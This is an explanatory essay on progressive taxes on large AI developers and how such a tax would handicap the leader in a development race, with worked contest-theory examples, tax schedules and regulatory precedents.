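# Progressive taxes on AI developers and their effect on close races

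## What a progressive AI tax is and how it bears on a race

A progressive AI tax charges the largest AI developers, or the largest training runs, a higher rate than smaller ones. Most income taxes work the same way, taking a larger share from people who earn more. The usual arguments for such a tax on AI are fairness and limiting concentrated power. It would also affect competition, because the developer paying the top rate will often be the one in front. In a race between developers, the tax would act as a handicap, a rule that makes winning harder for the stronger contestant by raising its costs or discounting its effort. Some horse races do this by making the better horses carry extra weight.

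### Why developers are said to race

The developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies like these signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories said that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its precautions because its rivals might. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even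 after its leaders had called for one.

All of this assumes that safety effort, meaning the resources or time a developer gives to reducing the chance of disaster, reduces its speed or performance. Staff who test a finished model for dangerous behaviour are not training the next one, and a model held back for outside evaluation earns nothing in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a company's account of its own conduct, so it deserves some scepticism. Amodei also argues that competition can encourage safety, because job candidates choose the company with the more responsible practices and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in the same practices. So safety effort probably doesn't always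 weaken a developer's position. Race models are mostly built on the assumption that it reduces speed, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe safety as a tax on capability.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose between a safe step and an unsafe one in each round. The safe step costs a little and moves a company forward by 1. The unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5 but adds to the chance that it loses all its winnings at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and then stops with probability 0.2 after each round, so it averages nine rounds. The company that has moved furthest takes the prize, and tied leaders split it. Over nine rounds, a company reaches 9 if it always plays safe and 13.5 if it always plays unsafe. A company that trails by 2 can draw level in four unsafe rounds against a rival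 that keeps playing safe.

Economists call this kind of competition a contest. Rivals spend effort they cannot recover to try to win a prize. For AI developers, the effort is largely money spent on researchers and on compute, the computing power used to build or run AI. The prize might be a dominant market position or, if the players are states, military supremacy. How much a player wants the prize depends partly on how bad losing would be. Roussel and colleagues model two superpowers and rate the winner's advantage from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. In one early race model, enmity is how much worse it is for a team if a rival succeeds than if the team itself does.

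The leader is the developer with the highest capability, a laggard is any developer behind it, and the lead is the capability gap between the leader and the next developer. The value of a lead depends on the decisiveness of the contest, which is how strongly a small advantage in effort or capability raises the chance of winning. In the two-company game above, a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. The extreme case is the all-pay contest, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays for their effort. In a lottery contest (or Tullock contest), which is much less decisive, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so a developer that supplies 60% of the effort wins 60% of the time. Uncertainty about the technology also makes the contest less decisive in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The leader almost always wins when the players know roughly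 how much capability they need to build superintelligence, but the laggard has a real chance when they don't.

Nobody knows how decisive the actual race is, and the effect of a handicap depends on it. A handicap that shifts the odds by a few points in a lottery contest could change the winner in an all-pay contest between close rivals.

It also matters who suffers when something goes wrong. In the two-company game, the setback falls only on the company that took the risks, which gives it a reason of its own to be careful. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over an AI system as a public harm that affects the developer and its rival alike. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers, and much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the choice. A policy such as a tax is worth considering when the harm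 is shared in this way.

### How the tax works

Any tax needs a base, the thing being taxed, and a rate, the charge on each unit of that base. Faivre and Cen (2026) add in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the authorities must be able to verify the base and that, if the tax is meant to change behaviour, the taxpayer must be able to reduce it.

The familiar choice is to tax profit. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a progressive tax on it. But a profit tax can miss a developer that is well ahead technically but unprofitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable in 2026 and paid no federal corporate income tax in the United States (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*), while Alphabet and Meta made large profits.

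The other main candidate is compute, measured either for one training run or for all of a firm's research in a year. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run. Heim and Koessler were writing about regulation and did not propose a tax, but the advantages they describe would also help a tax collector. Training compute is easy to calculate, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with spending, so a rule based on it can exempt small developers. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk.

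The rest of the design is the rate schedule. In an invented example, a unit of compute costs $1 million before tax. Each year, a developer pays no tax on its first 100 units (the threshold), 20% on the cost of the next 100, and 50% on the cost of any units above 200. A small developer uses 125 units a year and a large one uses 400.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the year | 125 units | 400 units |
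| Tax on the first 100 units | $0 | $0 |
| Tax on the next 100 units, at 20% | $5 million | $20 million |
| Tax on units above 200, at 50% | $0 | $100 million |
| Total tax | $5 million | $120 million |
| Marginal rate | 20% | 50% |
| Average rate | 4% | 30% |
| Average cost per unit, with tax | $1.04 million | $1.30 million |

The marginal rate is the tax rate on the next unit of compute a developer buys. The average rate is the developer's total tax divided by its total pre-tax spending on compute. A tax is progressive when the average rate rises with the size of the tax base. Both developers paid the same price per unit before the tax, but with it the large developer pays, on average, 1.25 times as much per unit as the small one.

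That ratio translates directly into compute if both developers keep their budgets fixed. Including tax, the small developer spends $130 million and the large one $520 million. Without the tax, they could buy 130 and 520 units of compute, a gap of 4 to 1. The tax reduces this to 125 and 400 units, or 3.2 to 1. Fixed budgets are a strong assumption, since a leader that badly wants to win might find more money.

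The average tax rate determines how many units a given budget can buy, while the marginal rate affects whether one more unit is worth buying. In the table, both happen to give the same handicap, since the next unit costs $1.50 million for the large developer and $1.20 million for the small one, which is also a ratio of 1.25. If the small developer used only 80 units, it would pay no tax, and the ratio would be 1.30 on average cost but 1.50 on the next unit.

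The schedule in the table is graduated, meaning the rate rises in steps and each rate applies only to the compute inside its own band. A flat rate of 20% on all compute would raise both developers' costs to $1.20 million a unit and leave the ratio at 1, so it might slow both but would not handicap either against the other. A single 20% rate that starts above 100 units is mildly progressive, because the exemption covers a larger share of the small developer's compute. The average rate would be 4% for the small developer and 15% for the large one, and the ratio would be about 1.11.

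A tax that jumps at a threshold works differently. Suppose any developer that uses more than 200 units owes 30% on all of its compute, including the first 200. The large developer still pays $120 million and the small one pays nothing. A developer at exactly 200 units also owes nothing, but its 201st unit would bring a tax bill of $60.3 million, so few would buy it. Faivre and Cen note that cutoffs give firms all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to restructure, relocate or stay just below the line. A graduated schedule has a milder version of this problem, because crossing into a new band raises the price of the next unit without changing the tax on earlier ones.

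Several recent American proposals pair a single rate with an exemption for small operators. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a House bill that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Any serious contender at the frontier would be far above that threshold, so the bill would hardly distinguish between a leader and its nearest rival. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax data center operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate" and exclude small local operators. At 3%, for example, the ratio would be only 1.03 even between a taxed operator and an exempt one. Ramzanali's list of 34 entries includes taxes on data centers, chips, tokens (the units of text that AI models process) and much else, but none is named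 as a tax on training or research compute.

### Calero's proposal

The closest real proposal is Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026). Calero is unsure whether slowing down is or ever will be desirable, but asks how governments should do it if they see strong evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment, or AI research automating itself faster than society can adapt.

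For research, he recommends three restrictions. A hard cap would limit the compute each company can use for research and development in a year. Just below the cap, companies would pay a convex tax, whose marginal rate rises as they use more compute. The tax would start only past a threshold, so small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap on single training runs would serve as a backstop, preventing a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one run. It would also help against cheating, because a giant training run is harder to disguise as ordinary customer use than scattered experiments are. Companies could earn a higher research cap by winning approval for a safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress.

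Calero's main reason for having a tax as well as a cap is that they suit different kinds of harm. Where harm jumps suddenly at some level of compute, a government wants certainty that nobody reaches that level, and a tax can't guarantee this because a rich enough company can pay it. Where harm rises smoothly, with each extra unit of compute leaving society slightly less time to adapt, no single stopping point is obviously right. A tax then lets the most valuable work continue and discourages the rest, whereas a cap has to ration compute by some cruder method. A tax also gives the government a better idea of the cost to the industry, though a poorer idea of how much compute companies will use, and it raises revenue that could pay for adaptation.

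He also argues that a limit creates what he calls an overhang. Chips and algorithms keep improving while the limit is in force, so the potential for a sudden leap once it is lifted grows. Under a tax, companies become willing to pay more as compute becomes more useful to them, so some of the progress happens gradually. The drawback is that the tax slows development less over time unless someone raises the rate.

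Calero concedes one exception to the efficiency argument, and it seems important for a race. Letting the highest bidders continue has no advantage if they are also the most dangerous users. They might be if the worry is AI that speeds up its own development, because a leader that expects to win by automating its research would have a strong reason to keep paying the tax.

In an earlier proposal, written for an AI governance hackathon, Sammet and Wale also wanted to slow AI with a tax, but they preferred a linear schedule to a convex one. They would tax training according to the size of the model and the amount of data, with a threshold to spare small projects. They worry that a discovery could let a smaller model do the same things as a dangerously large one. If the fee for a model of dangerous size were $1 trillion and a model half that size became equally capable, a linear fee would still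 be $500 billion, which nobody would pay, while a steeply convex fee might shrink by a factor of a million. Their schedule is more robust to that kind of error, but above the threshold it lacks the rising marginal rate that makes a convex tax fall hardest on the largest developer. They also acknowledge that a company that had already trained its large models would escape the tax on them and keep a strong market advantage, so a tax on new training could at first protect whoever was ahead when it began.

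Calero wants to slow progress, and any narrowing of the lead would be a side effect. He relies on hard caps to address misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and catastrophic misuse, and on the tax to give society more time to adapt. In a note, he mentions that company-level caps could let followers catch up with the leaders, which he considers worse for some risks. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to cut corners is likewise strongest when competitors are nearly level, though the model also has a laggard that races while the frontrunner pauses. Whether a progressive tax would make the race safer therefore depends on whether it narrows the lead, in capability as well as in compute, and on whether a narrower lead raises or lowers the danger.

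## The fairness and anti-concentration case for the tax

People who want to tax AI companies mostly argue about who should pay for the disruption AI may cause and who should control the companies that gain most from it. They seldom mention the race between AI companies. Four of their arguments bear on whether the largest developers should pay a higher rate, and these arguments support different tax bases.

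### Ability to pay

A company with more money to spare can give up a larger share of it with less hardship. US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Warren for TIME*, called for a tax on data centers' energy use under which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay." A flat tax would already do that, since a data center that uses ten times the energy would pay ten times the tax. The case for a progressive tax depends on the further claim that larger companies should pay a higher rate.

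For that claim to hold, the tax base has to measure what a company can spare. Profit is a fairly good measure of this and revenue is a bad one, because a 3% tax on revenue takes 7.5% of the profit of a company that keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, but 30% of the profit of one that keeps 10 cents. The Cato Institute (2026) makes this criticism of the data center tax designed by the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, who defend it as falling on the companies "most able to pay". Compute has a similar weakness, because a developer can make a loss and still pay for a very large training run with investors' money. Access to that money is arguably an ability to pay too, though it is harder to measure than profit. The argument also assumes that the company's owners bear the tax. If the company can raise its prices to cover the tax, its customers' ability to pay matters more.

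The American proposal closest to a progressive tax on AI developers is Senator Brian Schatz's plan for a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenues, which would pay for retraining workers (Axios, *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, 2026). A House bill from August 2026 would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Its rates would rise with national unemployment, not with a company's size. Amodei has also suggested a 3% revenue tax, and Fortune (2026) reports that he favors progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits.

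### The Windfall Trust's profit tax

Windfall Trust has worked out the profit version of the tax in more detail. Its first reason for the tax is that governments tax work more heavily than capital. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes take an average of 34.9% of the cost of employing someone, while the average statutory corporate tax rate is 20.2% and applies only to what remains after expenses. If AI systems replace many workers, income will move from heavily taxed work to lightly taxed capital.

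Windfall Trust also expects profits to concentrate in a few "superstar firms", perhaps two to ten in each industry. Such companies are already good at reducing their taxes, and Apple and Google pay about 15.6% worldwide. Much of the profit would be economic rent, meaning profit beyond what a company needs to keep operating and investing. Economists generally favor taxes on rent because they discourage little useful activity. There is also a moral reason to tax these profits, since AI companies built their products on public investment and collective human knowledge.

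Under the proposed tax, a company would move into higher brackets as its profit grew. In Windfall Trust's illustration, OpenAI would pay 30% or more on a profit of $100 billion, while a small family business would pay the default 20%. OpenAI would therefore owe at least $10 billion a year more than it would at the default rate.

A country that did this alone would encourage its largest companies to book their profits elsewhere. Windfall Trust would therefore build on an existing international agreement, which sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinationals with at least €750 million in revenue. Raising the minimum to perhaps 25% would put it above the ordinary rate in most countries, so it would work as a top bracket. Each country would choose its own rates for smaller companies. Windfall Trust roughly estimates that this would raise at least $400 billion more a year.

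A second change would affect which countries collect the money. Under the agreement's design, a quarter of a very large company's profit above a 10% margin becomes taxable where its customers are. Windfall Trust would raise that share to between 30% and 50%. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 billion on revenue of $300 billion, and a tenth of the revenue comes from France. Its profit above the 10% margin is $70 billion, so France could tax $1.75 billion of it under the current design and $3.5 billion if the share rose to half.

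Windfall Trust concedes that companies might split themselves up to stay in lower brackets, and that the politics are discouraging. The United States withdrew its support for the agreement in January 2025, and a deal in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from the minimum tax. As things stand, a higher minimum would not apply to most of the leading AI developers. A profit tax affects the incentive to race differently from a compute tax, because it takes a share of the profits from winning without changing the price of compute.

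### Larger runs and larger risks

The argument from risk supports taxing compute, particularly the compute used in a single training run. If a large run endangers people outside the company, the developer should pay for that danger. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and the standard rule sets its rate equal to the harm that one more unit of compute does to others.

Under this rule, a progressive rate is justified only if expected harm grows faster than compute. If harm grew in proportion to compute, larger runs would still be more dangerous, but every unit of compute would do the same harm and a flat rate would be correct. If a run four times as large created sixteen times the expected harm, for example, the last unit of the larger run would do four times as much harm as the last unit of the smaller one, and the marginal rate should be four times as high.

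Nobody has measured that curve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes a smooth relation between training compute and a model's prediction errors, and a bumpier one between compute and practical abilities. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then the ability rose sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. The jumps may still matter, since an attacker also needs a method that works. They show that the harm from extra compute could grow quickly at some points, but not that it keeps growing faster as runs get larger.

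The schedule would also go out of date. The article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. At that pace, a developer could train a model as capable as today's in eighteen months with a quarter of the compute, and would fall into a lower tax band.

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, starts from the same rule and suggests that the right rate might be negative, meaning a subsidy, because other people learn from each company's training runs and compute may therefore have benefits that the company doesn't capture. This is a fair point about ordinary technology. The objection fails only if the expected harm from a large run outweighs the benefit of what others learn from it, and people who fear catastrophe will disagree about that with people who don't, before they even consider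 a tax.

### Precedents for charging by size

Bank regulators already require more of institutions whose failure would do more harm to others. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, lists the world's most systemically important banks each year and sorts them into five buckets. According to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), banks in higher buckets must hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. S&P Global (2025) gives the capital surcharges for the first three buckets, and the Basel Committee's international standard sets the other two. The numbers of banks come from Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

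| Bucket | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 2% | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0 |

A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra $10 billion of capital in the first bucket and $20 billion in the third. The rate applies to all these assets, so the requirement jumps when a bank moves to a higher bucket. Some countries set higher surcharges than the standard requires. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face higher surcharges at home, although US Federal Reserve reforms could shrink the difference.

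The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains the reasoning behind the American version. A bank's expected impact is the probability that it fails multiplied by the harm its failure would do. The surcharge should bring a giant bank's expected impact down to that of a reference bank, the most important bank that the authorities would be willing to let fail. The Federal Reserve (2017) writes the condition as:

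F(f − k_r − k_GSIB) / F(f − k_r) = H(r) / H(GSIB)

The left side is the giant bank's probability of failure with the surcharge, divided by the reference bank's probability of failure. The symbol f is the point at which a bank can no longer operate, k_r is the reference bank's capital, and k_GSIB is the surcharge. On the right side, H is the harm each bank's failure would do. If the giant bank's failure would do twice as much harm as the reference bank's, the surcharge has to make it half as likely as the reference bank's.

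The bank keeps its extra capital and is safer for holding it, whereas a high tax on a training run does not directly make a developer safer and leaves it less money for testing the model. The banking precedent therefore seems to support stricter precautions for large developers more than it supports taxing them. A deposit would be closer to the banking rule. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a scheme in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. A government could require larger deposits for larger runs.

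AI laws already use size to decide who has to take precautions. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets no revenue threshold for these duties.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses both compute and revenue to determine a company's obligations. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

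Both laws impose duties rather than taxes. They are also weak precedents for a rising tax rate, because the compute-based duties do not grow once a developer crosses the threshold. A run of 10^27 operations triggers the same duties as a run just above 10^26. The leader and its closest rivals would normally all be above both thresholds.

### Checking the power of a few companies

Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly, with only a few sellers. They estimate that competing with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would take tens of billions of dollars in chips, plus billions more each year to run the models for customers. They ask what would restrain such a company if its goals diverged from the public's, and whether a government could still stop it once it had built AI with human-level general abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer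 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

A graduated tax would limit this power only if money is an important source of it and the tax takes enough to matter. A company that paid 30% on $100 billion of annual profit would still have $70 billion for lobbying, buying rivals or building more data centers. The tax also would not reduce the company's control over a technology that governments and other businesses depend on.

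If the aim is to limit dominance, market share is in principle the natural tax base. But officials would have to decide which products belong to the same market, and a company could owe more tax because a rival had failed. Profit is easier to assess and captures some of the gains from dominance. A compute tax would act earlier, on the resource that helps a company become dominant, but it would miss a company that dominated through its customers or data.

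Senator Bernie Sanders's plan addresses control of AI more directly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes a one-time transfer of half the equity of any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Newsday reports that a public fund would hold the shares, use their votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, and pay each person an annual dividend of more than $1,000. But the plan would also concentrate power, since the government would hold half the votes in every large AI company and the president would nominate all seven of the fund's commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. It would therefore not clearly solve the problem of too few people controlling AI.

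### Sparing small developers

Many regulatory costs are fixed. An audit that costs $1 million takes 10% of a $10 million budget and 0.01% of a $10 billion one. Small companies, universities and start-ups could therefore drop out of research that they would have done well, leaving the field to the largest companies.

This argument depends on the costs being fixed, and it justifies an exemption more than a rising rate. A single rate above a high threshold would spare a university laboratory as well as a schedule with ten bands would. Compute is a suitable tax base because it rises with spending. A profit tax already spares universities and most start-ups, but it also spares a very large developer that is losing money.

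Avoiding the tax would not make small developers competitive. Bornstein and Bedi calculate that answering ChatGPT's users takes at least 120,000 high-end chips, which would cost $3.6 billion to buy. They also note that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2023 went into private industry. An exemption would give small developers neither chips nor researchers, though the government could spend the tax revenue on computers for public research. A tax on the owners of large data centers could even hurt the start-ups it was meant to spare, because most of them rent their compute and their rents would probably rise. Taxing whoever trains the model would avoid this. Helping small developers reach the frontier would be a more ambitious goal, and in some race models additional serious contenders raise the risk.

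### ITIF's objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes any tax on compute. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* starts with productivity. Official projections have American labor productivity growing by 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s, and ITIF expects AI to help close the gap. It argues that a compute tax would make AI more expensive, so small firms would adopt less of it and existing users in drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection would pay more.

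This objection is strong against a tax on all compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 operations a year to answer users, about as many as they think it takes to train a leading model, so a general tax would fall heavily on everyday use. A tax on training or research compute above a threshold would not apply to everyday use. Developers would still try to recover the tax through higher prices, but a leader that paid more than its rivals could not raise its prices far without losing customers to them. The tax would also delay some better models and their benefits. Supporters who worry about catastrophe want some of that delay, so they cannot claim that it has no downside.

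ITIF also predicts that investment would move abroad, perhaps to Brazil, Mexico or the United Arab Emirates, and that global progress would hardly slow. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson raise the same concern about two Senate proposals that do not cover data centers outside the United States. They would rather tax the profits from companies' investments and let the companies deduct the costs.

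A government could answer this by taxing a company's research compute wherever it is located. The Senate staff, who have not settled how to treat foreign data centers, point out that the American lead in infrastructure and other barriers unrelated to tax may keep many companies from leaving. Neither answer applies to a foreign developer that pays no American tax. If the leader is American and its closest rival is not, a national tax would handicap only the leader. ITIF's objection is most serious in that case, and answering it would take an international agreement of the kind Windfall Trust wants.

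The other two objections concern revenue and jobs. ITIF calculates that labor's share of national income, about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1% a year. ITIF adds that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. These are reasonable objections to a tax justified by what has happened so far, but Windfall Trust is preparing for AI that breaks with the historical pattern, and calls its plan a long-term strategy. The House bill offers another possible reply, since it ties the tax rate to unemployment and keeps it low unless jobs disappear. Neither objection affects the arguments from risk or power, because those don't depend on job losses or falling tax revenue.

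### Three separate aims

Supporters of these taxes often fail to distinguish between sharing the gains from AI, limiting the power of AI companies and making the race closer. Sharing the gains takes revenue, and the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that raising revenue conflicts with restraining AI. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks its own base. Under the invented schedule described earlier, the large developer pays $120 million on 400 units of compute. If it used only 200 units because of the tax, it would pay $20 million. The government would have restrained the leader but collected $100 million less.

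Limiting a company's power means giving people outside it some control over what it does. Public voting shares or legal duties could do that even if the company stayed far ahead of its rivals. Conversely, two evenly matched companies could both have too much power over everyone else.

Only the third aim requires a narrower lead. Someone can support a progressive tax to share the gains or limit power without believing that a closer race is safer. But if the tax is on compute and the leader uses the most of it, the tax may bring the race closer anyway. If that turned out to be dangerous, they would have good reason to prefer taxing something else, or public shares.

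## What a handicap does to effort in a contest

Economists have studied handicaps since at least the early 1980s, mostly in promotions, lobbying and sport. They usually advise the organizer of an uneven contest to handicap the favorite, because both sides try harder when the outcome is open. If AI developers behaved the same way, a tax that held back the leader could speed up the whole race. The effect would depend on how the handicap works and how decisive the contest is. The economists' models don't include a progressive tax on AI developers, so applying them to one goes beyond the original research.

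### Effort in a lottery contest

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth V. The leader pays c1 for each unit of effort and the laggard pays c2, which is higher. Effort here can simply mean compute, and the leader might pay less for it because it designs its own chips. If the leader supplies x1 units and the laggard x2, the leader wins with probability p1 = x1/(x1 + x2). Its expected profit is

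V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c1·x1

One more unit of effort raises the leader's chance of winning by x2/(x1 + x2)². The leader keeps adding effort until the value of that gain has fallen to the cost of the unit, and the laggard does the same:

V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1

V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2

Adding the two equations gives total effort, and putting the total back into each one gives the separate efforts:

x1 + x2 = V/(c1 + c2)

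x1 = V·c2/(c1 + c2)²

x2 = V·c1/(c1 + c2)²

These are the two-player case of a formula that Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2010), in *Leveling the Lobbying Process*, use for any number of contestants. The leader's chance of winning comes to c2/(c1 + c2). Multiplying each effort by its cost shows that both sides spend the same amount of money, and that the amount depends only on the prize and the odds:

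c1·x1 = c2·x2 = V·p1·p2

The product p1·p2 is largest, at 0.25, when the chances of winning are equal. It is 0.24 when they are 60–40, 0.16 at 80–20 and 0.09 at 90–10. Spending is therefore highest in an even race, but it changes little when the race is close to even. Turning a 60–40 race into an even one raises spending by about 4%, while turning a 90–10 race into an 80–20 one raises it by about 78%.

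Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, find the same pattern in a much wider class of contests. A contestant with a slim chance gives up, and one who expects an easy win slacks off. Fu and Wu connect this logic to Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen's 1981 model of promotions as tournaments between workers. Effort and luck decide who wins, so extra effort helps a worker only if it changes the ranking, which is most likely when the workers are evenly matched. Handicapping the abler worker can therefore give both a reason to work.

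Now suppose the prize is $100, the leader pays $1 per unit of effort and the laggard pays $2. The leader supplies 22.2 units and the laggard 11.1, for a total of 33.3. Each spends $22.20, and the leader wins two times out of three.

A government then puts a 100% tax on the leader's compute and exempts the laggard. Both now pay $2 per unit, and each buys 12.5 units. The race is now even, and each side's spending rises to $25, including the leader's tax. Total effort falls by a quarter, to 25 units, because half of the leader's spending goes to the government. The laggard adds only 1.4 units, while the leader cuts 9.7. The laggard's expected profit rises from $11.10 to $25, and the leader's falls from $44.40 to $25.

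The example generalizes because total effort in a two-player lottery contest is V/(c1 + c2). Raising either developer's cost always lowers total effort, whatever it does to the odds, and lowering the laggard's cost raises it. If the government subsidized the laggard's compute down to $1 a unit and left the leader alone, the race would be just as even, but each side would supply 25 units, for a total of 50. A government that taxed the leader and used the money to subsidize its rivals' compute would therefore undo some of the slowdown.

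### Discounting the leader's effort

Most research on handicaps concerns a different kind of rule, which gives less weight to the favorite's effort without changing its costs. Franke and colleagues give the example of a politician who listens more readily to weak lobbyists. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a government buyer that favors smaller developers, so the leader has to offer a much better model to win the same contract.

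If the buyer counts the leader's effort at half, the leader must spend $2 on two units to get credit for one. The laggard also pays $2 per counted unit, so each side supplies 12.5 counted units and wins half the time. The leader has to produce 25 real units to get credit for 12.5, so total effort is 37.5 units, compared with 33.3 without a handicap and 25 with the tax.

The tax and the discount are equally burdensome to the developers, since each side spends $25 and has an even chance of winning under both. But $12.50 of the leader's spending goes to the government under the tax, while all of it goes into compute under the discount, so the leader builds something larger than it would have with no handicap.

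The standard case for levelling relies largely on discounts of this kind. In *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) prove that when two players have the same information, a scoring rule that exactly offsets the stronger player's advantage always maximizes expected total effort. This holds even if neither player knows at first what the prize is worth. In *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, Goel and Goyal (2023) get a similar result with a milder rule that helps the weaker player only when the contest ends in a tie.

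In one contest Goel and Goyal analyze, a player wins outright with probability x1/(x1 + 2·x2), where x1 is its own effort and x2 is its rival's, and the players tie if neither wins outright. Suppose the stronger player values the prize at 100, the weaker one values it at 50, and effort costs both of them 1 per unit. Their formula gives a total effort of 24 if ties always go to the stronger player, 30.75 if a coin toss settles them, and 37.5 if they always go to the weaker player. Both players work harder as the tie-breaking rule shifts in the weaker player's favor.

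In these papers, effort is the thing to maximize. That makes sense for an employer or a sports league, and perhaps for a politician who collects the lobbyists' money. In an AI race, effort means research and training, and people who want to slow the race regard more of it as the harm. For them, the rules that increase effort are the ones to avoid. These probably include a procurement preference for small developers, even though it looks like a mild way to limit the leader's power.

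### Effort in an all-pay contest

In an all-pay contest, neither developer can settle on a fixed amount of effort, because its rival would then either exert slightly more and win or give up. Each developer therefore has to choose its effort at random, according to a set of probabilities. Che and Gale (2006) work out these probabilities for two contestants with unequal costs in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a reply to critics of their earlier article of the same name.

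With the same prize and costs as before, the laggard never supplies more than 50 units of effort, because 50 units at $2 each would cost as much as the prize. The leader could therefore guarantee victory with just over 50 units and keep about $50 in profit.

The leader has to choose its effort in a way that makes every amount from 0 to 50 equally attractive to the laggard. Otherwise the laggard would always choose the best amount and become predictable. An effort of x costs the laggard 2x, so its chance of winning with that effort must be 2x/100. The leader produces these odds by picking its own effort at random, with every amount between 0 and 50 equally likely, for an average of 25 units.

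The laggard's effort must likewise leave the leader with an expected profit of $50 at every level of effort the leader might choose. An effort of x costs the leader x, so its chance of winning must be (50 + x)/100. Even an effort barely above zero must win half the time, so the laggard stays out of the race half the time. Otherwise it spreads its effort evenly between 0 and 50. The laggard's average effort, including the times it stays out, is 12.5. Total expected effort is 37.5, and the leader wins three times out of four.

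With the 100% tax, certain victory costs the leader the whole $100, so it can no longer count on any profit. The laggard then has no reason to stay out, so it spreads its effort evenly over the whole range and averages 25 units. The leader still averages 25, because its effort depends on what keeps the laggard indifferent, and the laggard's cost hasn't changed. Total expected effort rises from 37.5 to 50, and the entire increase comes from the laggard.

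| Contest and handicap | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning | Spending by each side, tax included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no handicap | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% | $22.20 |
| Lottery, 100% tax on the leader | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% | $25 |
| Lottery, leader's effort counted at half | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50% | $25 |
| All-pay, no handicap | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% | $25 |
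| All-pay, 100% tax on the leader | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | $50 |
| All-pay, leader's effort counted at half | 50 | 25 | 75 | 50% | $50 |

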